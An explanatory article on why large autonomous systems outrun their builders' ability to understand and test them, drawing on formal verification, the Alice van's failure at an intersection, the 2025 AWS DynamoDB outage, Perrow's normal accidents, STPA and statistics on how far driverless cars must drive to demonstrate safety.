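# The complexity barrier in engineering large autonomous systems, and how formal methods respond

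## What is the complexity barrier?

The complexity barrier is the point at which a system has more possible interactions than its builders can understand or test. Engineers can build systems past that point, and these often work, but engineers can no longer predict everything they will do. The problem is most severe for autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings and decide what to do without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless cars, flight controllers, the software that manages cloud data centres, and AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. Engineers use formal methods, a branch of computer science, to try to regain some of that ability to predict by proving mathematically what a program or machine can and cannot do.

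In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, interviewed Paulo Tabuada, a control engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, for *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems* (computers that control physical machinery). The interviewer asked whether the capacity to make systems autonomous would outpace the capacity to assure their safety. Tabuada replied that it already had: "Our ability to create large complex systems is far ahead of our understanding" of what makes them safe.

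One of his own projects began with a much smaller case, a set of rules two colleagues had written to make two-legged robots walk. The robots did well on flat ground and badly on uneven terrain. Although the rules came from common sense, nobody could predict how they would affect the robots' motion, and a small change to them could produce completely different behaviour. A walking robot has few parts compared with a data centre, so size alone does not explain the difficulty.

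### One phrase, several limits

The phrase "complexity barrier" has no single agreed meaning. Terry Winograd, an early AI researcher, used it in the title of a 1973 conference paper, *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again*, where "again" suggests that the phrase was already well worn. Writers have since used it, or a similar one, for limits on what people can understand, what they can test and what a computer can calculate. Easing one of these limits does not necessarily ease the others.

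The most familiar limit is on understanding. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which concerns large corporate computer systems, defines a "cognitive complexity wall" as the threshold beyond which a system's dependencies exceed what a team "can hold in its head". In *Agentic Software*, Cao (2026) counts the possible patterns of interaction among a system's parts. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n parts, and each pair either interacts or does not, which gives 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 possible patterns. Five parts allow 1,024 patterns and ten allow about 35 trillion, while the human capacity to reason about them does not grow. Cao acknowledges that this is an upper bound. It is a loose one, because real systems use few of the patterns and nobody understands a machine by listing them. Cao expects AI agents to escape the limit because their capacity grows with computing power.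 They may, but the people responsible for the system would understand it no better.

Testing has a separate limit, which can apply even to systems that people understand perfectly well. Joseph Sifakis points out in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can test a system exhaustively only if it has no memory and a finite set of inputs. Some simple circuits meet these conditions, but a car does not, since its speed alone can take infinitely many values.

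The limit on computation is that mathematical analysis of a system can take longer than anyone can wait, even with a perfect description of the system. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses "complexity barriers" in this sense. In its illustrative figures, the error rates that a computer can feasibly verify are above one in a hundred, while those that aviation or medicine require are below one in a million, with a "death valley" in between. Such results usually describe the worst cases in a broad class of systems. A particular system with a well-chosen structure can be far easier to check, which is the reason for much of the hope for formal methods.

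### A car that brakes for obstacles

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with the example of a car that drives in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. The car's *state* is the values of everything that can affect what it does next. For now, these are its speed v and its distance d from the obstacle. An *execution* is one possible history of the car, as a sequence of states ending in a standstill or a crash. A *specification* is a precise statement of what must or must not happen, in this case that d must never fall below zero.

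For a real road the specification needs more care. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, write the rule against collisions as

□(FP(x, θ) ∩ Obs = ∅)

The box means "at every moment". FP is the ground that the car covers when its front bumper is at x and its heading is θ, and Obs is the ground that other vehicles and obstacles cover. The formula requires that the two never overlap. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a *safety property*.

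A *model* is a mathematical description that stands in for the real car during analysis. The simplest model of braking assumes a constant deceleration b. Speed squared then falls by 2b with every metre travelled, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 40 metres. The model is also an *abstraction*, because it leaves out details such as wet tarmac, a slope, and the delay before the brakes bite. Engineers can rely on an abstraction to check a safety property only if it still includes everything the real car might do.

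Suppose a tester starts the car at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the obstacle, and watches it stop. The tester has learned about one execution. Starting at 21 metres per second would be a different test, as would starting at any speed in between.

A proof instead uses the relation between speed and distance during braking. With each metre of braking, v² falls by 2b, and so does 2bd, because the obstacle is one metre nearer, so the difference v² − 2bd never changes. If it is zero or less when braking begins, it stays that way. Since v² cannot be negative, d cannot be negative either, and the car never hits the obstacle. This argument covers every starting speed and distance that meets the condition, which is infinitely many executions, without running any of them. Its central step is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. More generally,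 Sifakis notes that testing can refute the claim that all states are safe by finding an unsafe one, but only verification can establish it, and only for the behaviour that a model describes.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) shows why that last qualification matters. It tested eight open autopilots to see whether a car that can stop safely from one state can also stop safely from the states it passes through while braking. This is true when deceleration is constant, but it did not hold for seven of the eight autopilots. Two of them, Apollo and Autoware, needed 26.0 and 22.1 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when they began braking at that speed than when they had slowed to it from 30. Speed and distance therefore cannot have been the whole state, because something about how the manoeuvre began also affected the stopping distance.

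The Carla autopilot's acceleration was also inconsistent. It crossed a junction safely from one starting point, but when the testers restarted it from a state it had passed through on that run, it accelerated less and hit the oncoming car.

Li and colleagues conclude that without this kind of consistency, even a requirement as simple as braking before an obstacle may need an infinite number of tests. Their distances were measured on open autopilots and are little guide to any commercial fleet, but the same reasoning applies. Passing one test is evidence that a system would pass similar tests only if its design ensures this. The proof above also fails for Apollo. Its algebra is correct, but it assumes constant deceleration, and Apollo does not brake that way. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues put it, provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system.

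### What autonomy adds

Ordinary software also has more states than anyone can list. To explain what autonomy changes, Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, treats a system's degree of autonomy as the product of three factors: the complexity of its environment, the complexity of its mission, and the absence of human intervention. A lift runs all day without an operator, but Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, class it as automated rather than autonomous because its surroundings and task are so simple.

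A model of an autonomous system now has to include the world around it. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) lists some of what a driverless car will meet: unpredictable cyclists, a police officer's hand signals, badly marked diversions, a passenger who falls ill. Builders of critical systems have traditionally identified dangerous situations in advance and prepared for the worst case of each. Sifakis argues that a car's surroundings are too open for this, even when the car is no more automated than an aircraft.

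Complex missions bring conflicting goals. Singapore's official driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid them to cross a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle on a road with such a line. Unless the lane is very wide, the car must either break one of the rules or stay where it is. No proof technique helps here, because no way of passing satisfies the specification. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority in every such conflict. Harel and Marron doubt that the people responsible can prescribe all these choices in advance.

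Designers have usually separated the situations a system can handle from those it cannot, and left the second group to human operators. A system without an operator loses that safeguard, though Sifakis thinks removing people does not always make the design harder. Partial automation has its own problems, as when a car drives itself but expects an inattentive human to take over at a moment's notice.

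Another partial solution failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested checks at once that the requests piled up in a shared queue, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) reported cars freezing mid-ride. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve for an operator who treats each vehicle as independent.

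### The dispute over formal methods

That queue is a hidden interaction, an effect of one part on another that no designer wrote down or expected. Systems also cross the barrier because of faulty abstractions, simplified models that omit something important, as the assumption of constant deceleration does for Apollo. The remaining source is accumulated complexity, which builds up because engineers mostly modify and reuse what already exists.

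Whether formal methods can handle this complexity is disputed. Tabuada thought in 2014 that they could, if engineers limited the designs they used. He told MIRI that no technique can verify every design an engineer might think of, so engineers should confine themselves to a narrower class and have a computer generate control programs that are correct by construction. This would rule out some good designs. For instance, a car's software might be allowed to act when a single delay passes a threshold, but not on the average of several delays. He compared these limits to the ones builders accept when they work with brick or timber framing, and expected that it would not take long to find a few techniques that could guarantee the safety of highly autonomous systems.

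Sifakis, who helped invent one of the classical formal methods, doubts that they fit such systems. In 2018 he wrote that formal methods had failed to raise computing to the level of the mature engineering disciplines, and he recommended them for small systems, where the effort is manageable. Five years later Sifakis and Harel judged that the complexity of autonomous systems "defeated" traditional model-based techniques, and that simulation and testing were the only realistic way to validate a whole system. *Abstraction Engineering* (2024) gives a similar reason for pessimism: small changes to a system's design or training can have large effects, while traditional formal analysis often depends on breaking a system into a hierarchy of parts.

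His position is narrower than outright rejection. In November 2026 he signed a joint statement by Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, which calls for rigorous design, verification and evaluation around the AI model. It says that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which agents built on large language models lack. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes formal methods for autonomous systems as a distinct research area with its own conference tracks, and notes that some standards can require such methods. The field's popularity is weak evidence of its success, however, and the survey warns that formal results may not give regulators the assurance they expect.

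Sifakis and Tabuada may disagree less than their statements suggest. The autopilot study that Sifakis co-wrote in 2025 found that testing cannot supply the needed guarantees either, unless designers make autopilots consistent enough to test. A car that passes a hard case should also pass easier ones, and a manoeuvre should unfold the same way from any point along it. These requirements restrict design, much as Tabuada wanted, though they serve testing instead of proof. It is still unclear whether any class of designs narrow enough to check can include a machine that learns to see and drives on an open road. For autopilots that use a single trained network from camera to steering wheel, Li and colleagues find it "difficult to imagine" how to guarantee even the first kind of consistency by design.

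## How do parts that each work combine into a failure?

Parts that each work as their designers intended can interact in hidden ways and produce behaviour that nobody intended. One well-documented case is Alice, a converted Ford van that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered in the 2007 Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran this contest for driverless vehicles on a course with live traffic.

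### Alice at the intersection

Alice's design was partly a response to the team's failure in DARPA's 2005 race, where it had relied on a central software module to direct all the others when something went wrong. Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, blame the failure mainly on this module, which could not respond properly to certain combinations of faults and had become too complex to verify. For 2007 the team divided the work among separate modules, each of which dealt with its own faults and reported the ones it could not resolve to the module above. Wongpiromsarn and Murray argued that the team could then test every module more thoroughly in isolation and would find most bugs at that stage.

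A team of 50 students and researchers spent 15 months on the van. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*, count 48 programs and more than 100 threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time) in its software, while Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, gives about 25 programs and 200 threads. The team tested each component against assumptions about the others that Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal". It also ran extensive simulations and let the van drive itself for more than 300 miles.

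Four parts were involved in what happened next. A path planner chose the van's path, and a path follower calculated the steering and acceleration needed to stay on it. An obstacle-avoidance component could override the follower and brake hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. Finally, the software that drove the hardware limited how quickly it steered the wheels at low speed, to protect the steering motor's gearbox (Linderoth, Soltesz and Murray, 2008, *Nonlinear Lateral Control Strategy for Nonholonomic Vehicles*).

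One of the three qualifying tests required Alice to stop at a T-junction, turn left into traffic that had the right of way, and keep circling for 30 minutes among 10 to 12 human-driven vehicles. As the van pulled away, the planner produced a path with a sharp left turn, but the wheels could not turn fast enough to follow it. The obstacle-avoidance component detected the deviation and braked, and the planner drew a new path from the van's new position. According to Mitra and colleagues, this path turned even more sharply to try the merge again. Braking had also brought the van back to the low speeds at which the steering limit applied, so it left the new path too, and the cycle repeated.

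Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that the autonomous vehicle Alice completed two of its three qualifying tests but failed to qualify for the race because of the third, which tested merging. Alice behaved unsafely on both attempts at that test. It stuttered in the middle of the intersection and nearly caused a collision.

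Linderoth and colleagues report that Alice had 3.55 metres between its axles, a minimum turning radius of 7.35 metres, and front wheels that could turn by at most 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. The wheel angle φ for a turn of radius r follows from tan φ = L/r, where L is the distance between the axles, so Alice's tightest turn required a wheel angle of about 26 degrees. Reaching that angle from straight ahead would take more than two seconds, and a van moving at 3 metres per second covers nearly 7 metres in that time. No controller can follow a path at that speed if it goes from straight to the tightest turn within those 7 metres.

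The planner could produce such paths because the team had split planning into two steps. Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2008), in *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment*, explain that one program chose the shape of the path and another then assigned speeds to it, which simplified the planning and made it fast enough to run in real time. The designers of the path follower assumed that speed planning would always keep the required steering rate within the limit, so they treated steering as a separate problem. The team's diagnosis of the incident implies that this assumption failed at the intersection.

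Each of the four parts followed its own rules. The limiter protected the gearbox, and the follower steered towards the path as fast as the limiter allowed. The obstacle-avoidance component braked because the deviation was large, and the planner replaced a path that had failed. Wongpiromsarn's remedy is for the path planner to take account of the limits that the controller imposes, although one could fault the speed planning for not meeting the follower's assumption. In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues later derived mathematically which paths the van could follow safely.

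The engineers had anticipated this general kind of trouble. Du Toit and colleagues describe how Alice might have backed away from an obstacle, found a path, driven forward, detected a collision and backed away again, repeating the cycle indefinitely. The engineers added exits from this loop and others like it. But this work covered the logic of a single module, which they could draw as a diagram of about ten states. The loop at the intersection passed through the planner, follower, brakes and steering motor, and no module's diagram contained all of it.

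### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A similar failure occurred on a much larger scale at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, which is a database service. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the failure also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

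AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names into network addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these entries, so AWS automates the work. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic, and programs called Enactors apply it. Three Enactors run independently in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

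An Enactor follows two precautions. Before it starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes any plans that are much older than its own. On 19 October these precautions combined as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked up one of these, applied it quickly to every entry and started its clean-up.
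3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its original check, wrote its old plan over the new one in the main entry for the region.
4. The clean-up identified that plan as many generations out of date and deleted it.

The deletion removed every address from the entry. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

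Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process gets there first. AWS describes it as a "latent defect", so its software was partly at fault, but the defect is hard to find by examining either precaution alone. The check keeps old plans from replacing new ones as long as no other Enactor applies a newer plan between the check and the update. The clean-up is safe as long as no old plan is in use, which the check was supposed to ensure. The defect would not have shown up in a test with only one Enactor running.

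Engineers restored the DNS entries by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a "lease" on each server every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually got the system working again by restricting new requests and restarting machines.

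New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some of them without working connections. Automatic health checks failed on these servers and took healthy equipment out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered another safeguard, which withdrew more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers disabled that safeguard and the capacity came back. As with Alice's obstacle avoidance, a protective mechanism was prolonging the problem.

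A safeguard can depend on a specific assumption about how a system will fail. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the account-data system if requests to that system failed. But the system returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the bypass never started and the site blocked legitimate customers.

### Telephone features and trading programs

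Telephone engineers were already studying such problems in the 1980s, under the name *feature interaction*. Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives, and a service that forwards calls when the line is busy. Each feature has a clear specification, but when a second call arrives during a conversation, both specifications apply and require different actions. Neither specification covers which feature takes priority, so engineers have to decide.

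Other interactions involve no visible conflict. A parent might block calls from the home telephone to a particular number. If a child calls a friend who forwards calls to that number, the call can still go through. Both features work, but together they defeat the parent's purpose because the specification of blocking refers to the number dialled, not the person who finally answers.

A telephone company that controls its whole network can at least make a rule for each conflict it discovers, but this is much harder when different organisations own the parts. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The official inquiry found that a single, unusually urgent sale of $4.1 billion of futures contracts triggered a complicated series of reactions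 among high-speed trading programs. The article attributes the crash to these interactions, not to a software bug. Competing firms owned the programs, and each firm could change its own without telling the others.

The article concludes that the usual engineering method of dividing a system into parts, building them and joining them together cannot work for such "coalitions of systems", because nobody has the authority to decide how the parts should interact. This conclusion does not apply to Alice or DynamoDB, because each had a single owner who could have written down the missing requirement if anyone had noticed the omission.

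### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents of this kind however carefully people run them. He started with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced emergency cooling when the reactor needed more.

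Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that its operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has *tight coupling* if events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little room to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops another from teaching. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow thought society should abandon them.

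He also warned that safety devices and backups add interactions of their own. The AWS outage supports this warning, because the race could happen only between two Enactors, and AWS ran three for reliability. This does not show that a single Enactor would have been safer, because AWS's summary covers only one outage and not any that the spare Enactors prevented.

The outage also illustrates coupling. Customers' servers that were already running when it began stayed healthy, but new ones could not start normally because they needed a working lease and fresh network settings. Perrow, however, defined a system accident as an unexpected interaction of several *failures*. No component failed in Alice's case, so his theory does not strictly cover it.

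A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed Perrow's pessimism. From the mid-1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central command while complexity requires local discretion, and that no organisation can provide both. The Berkeley group found that carriers switched between the two. In routine periods, officers followed the chain of command. When flight operations became intense, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw a danger.

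These studies show that good organisation can make hazardous work much safer, but the researchers had chosen organisations with good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, where there was every reason to be careful. He found a series of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better than the Berkeley work did. The Berkeley findings also depend on people who can notice trouble and intervene. AWS had such people, and they ended the outage, though they took 50 minutes to identify its source, whereas Alice had nobody on board to recognise that the merge was going badly.

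A different objection is that Perrow's categories are hard to measure. Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), complained that Perrow gave no clear criteria for deciding how complex or tightly coupled a system is. An analyst can then call a system complex because it had an accident, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. Engineers have since proposed many numerical measures of complexity, but these give conflicting results. Elks and Collins, in *Complexity-Awareness in the Design of Safety Critical and High Integrity Systems*, cite a 2021 comparison of six measures on randomly generated networks. All six rose with the number of connections, but they differed on whether a larger network is more complex and whether dividing it into modules makes it less so. Perrow's two properties are therefore useful for describing a system's weaknesses, but not for predicting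 how often it will fail.

### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, thinks both sides of this debate confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, as Alice's parts did, but safety depends on how the parts behave together. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. The cause can be a broken part, but it can also be a missing requirement, a command that comes at the wrong time, or a controller that acts on an inaccurate picture of what it controls. The delayed Enactor had an inaccurate picture because its information about which plan was newest had gone out of date.

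Leveson includes managers and regulators among the controllers. An example in Elks and Collins shows why. Boeing's MCAS software, which could push down the nose of a 737 Max, was originally meant for cruising flight and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to slow flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the software's safety classification, which determines how rigorously engineers must check it. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed that the classification was out of date.

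STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. It has four steps, and Alice's merge can serve as an illustration:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss here is a collision. One hazard is that the van stops or crawls across a lane whose traffic has the right of way.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The diagram shows which parts send commands to which others and what information comes back, from the planner down to the brakes and steering.
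3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Braking is usually safe, but in the middle of this intersection it creates the hazard.
4. *Find the scenarios that lead to them.* Analysts ask why the obstacle-avoidance component might brake there. One answer is that the van has left its path because the planner took no account of the steering limit.

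The last step yields a new requirement that the planner must never issue a path the van cannot follow at its current speed. Wongpiromsarn proposed a similar remedy after the event. The analysis needs only a diagram of the controls, so engineers can do it before writing any code, when the design is still easy to change.

The illustration benefits from hindsight, however. Analysts in 2007 would have had to ask the same questions about every command in the van and recognise the important answer among the rest. STPA would have made them consider braking as a possible danger, which a search for broken parts might never have done, but it could not guarantee that they would think of the steering limit. It also doesn't show how to design a system with fewer dangerous interactions. Elks and Collins, who were developing a computing platform for nuclear plant safety systems, found STPA "not design oriented"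 for this reason and wrote their own rules to keep the design simple. They still planned an STPA study as part of checking the result.

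## Why can nobody check every interaction by hand or by testing?

Engineers can't review every interaction by hand because there are too many, even in a system the size of Alice, Caltech's driverless van. Its 48 programs form 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs. An engineer who spent an hour on each pair would finish in about seven months. The 17,296 groups of three would take more than eight years, and the 194,580 groups of four would take nearly a century. Groups of four matter because the loop that stopped Alice at the intersection ran through four parts. There are 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, groups of all sizes, because each program is either in a group or out of it.

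Most of these groups never interact in a way that matters, and engineers sensibly ignore them. But engineers have to decide which groups to ignore, and they can easily leave out a hidden interaction.

Programs that run at the same time can also interact differently depending on the order of their steps. Suppose two threads carry out ten steps each. The computer can interleave them in any way that keeps each thread's own steps in sequence, so each ordering is a choice of which 10 of the 20 places go to the first thread. There are 184,756 such orderings. A third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion, and Alice had more than 100 threads. Repeating a test does not cover these orderings systematically, because the computer tends to produce the same common ones. The race that disabled Amazon's DynamoDB occurred only in an uncommon ordering, in which a program stalled between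 checking its plan and finishing the update.

### State explosion

A system with n on-off variables has 2ⁿ possible states, so each new variable doubles the total. Ten variables give 1,024 states, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. When engineers join two parts, their numbers of states multiply, so 48 programs with ten states each would have 10⁴⁸ combined states. Computer scientists call this exponential growth *state explosion*.

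A single 64-bit whole number can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need 585 years to check them all. A real program never reaches many of its possible states, but engineers still have to work out which ones it can reach. According to a US Air Force technology plan for 2010–30, quoted in Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, the lack of ways to verify "near-infinite state systems" prevented all but fairly low levels of autonomy from being certified.

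Exhaustive testing works for very small devices, but it covers only the conditions under which the tests are run. Sandia National Laboratories (2011), in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security*, compares two circuits that add a pair of one-bit numbers. Both circuits gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. But when engineers made each logic gate fail 1% of the time to imitate untested conditions, one circuit averaged 0.10 wrong output bits and the other 0.73.

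### How long a test has to run

Testers who cannot try every state usually run the system under realistic conditions, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail in future. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation shows how low a failure rate that result supports.

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs n to be large enough that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

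(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So if a system failing at the target rate would average one failure every N miles, the tester needs about 3N miles without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers on American roads, where the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require driving until about 96 people had died. That would take 8.8 billion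 miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Estimates of the distance needed to prove that driverless cars are *safer* than human drivers are also in the billions of miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists figures of 5 billion from RAND and Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, for different degrees of improvement. It criticizes all three models for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock derived their figure of 275 million miles without that distribution, so the criticism does not apply to it.

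### What driverless fleets have logged

These distances seemed out of reach in 2016, because Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By September 2026 its successor, Waymo, had covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure as an 82% reduction. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,025 that Waymo's benchmark predicts for human drivers.

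A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Waymo chose the benchmark. An independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Road testing can therefore answer questions about common events. Kalra and Paddock expected this and calculated that a few million miles could be enough to assess injury rates.

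Deaths are much harder to assess. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just be distinguishable from theirs. The comparison is also loose, because the national rate covers every kind of road and weather, while robotaxis work in selected cities. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but p may change as a company improves its software.

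Some safety researchers think Kalra and Paddock asked the wrong question. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, points out that nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first. Its author and colleagues therefore calculated how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence people already had, instead of starting from nothing. This is more realistic and can reduce the test distance needed. But the conclusion then depends on how good the earlier evidence was, which someone has to justify without using the road miles.

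### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft have much stricter targets than cars. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the same formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

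They also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. In one experimental program, removing bugs had reduced the failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because programmers would find it only when it caused a failure, which would hardly ever happen.

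The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that the failures are independent, because programmers may all get the same hard case wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently.

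Tests cannot rule out rarer joint failures. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Measuring the rate of joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system, because a joint failure is itself an interaction.

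The argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measuring reliability is unlikely to be practical for every system, but shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case and warns that ignoring this in a standard could miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

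### Choosing the combinations to test

A tester who chooses inputs deliberately can do much better than one who treats the system as a sealed box and waits for failures to turn up. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined records of software failures in products such as medical devices, a web browser and a web server to find how many factors, meaning inputs or settings, had to take particular values together to trigger each failure. Usually it was one or two, and no failure in their data needed more than six. If that is generally true, testers of a system with 48 on-off switches need only a set of tests in which every small group of switches takes every combination of values, rather than all 2⁴⁸ settings.

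Such a set can be remarkably small, because each test covers many groups at once. For pairs of switches, nine tests are enough:

1. Number the tests from 1 to 9, and give each switch a different set of four tests in which it is on. Every set includes test 1. There are 56 such sets, more than enough for 48 switches.
2. Take any two switches. Both are on in test 1.
3. Their sets are different but the same size, so each switch is on in some test where the other is off.
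4. Their sets share test 1, so together they include at most seven tests. Both switches are off in the remaining two or more.

Every pair of switches therefore goes through all four combinations of on and off. Covering larger groups takes more tests, at least 64 for groups of six, but the number grows slowly as switches are added. This is the best reply to the counting argument at the start of the section, because it makes the 2⁴⁸ figure largely irrelevant for software whose failures follow the NIST pattern.

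The evidence for this pattern is weaker for autonomous systems. Kuhn's group could study only failures that people had noticed and diagnosed, and people are less likely to notice or diagnose a failure that needs ten rare conditions at once. Most of the software they studied was also unlike a vehicle's control system, where timing, feedback and continuous quantities matter more.

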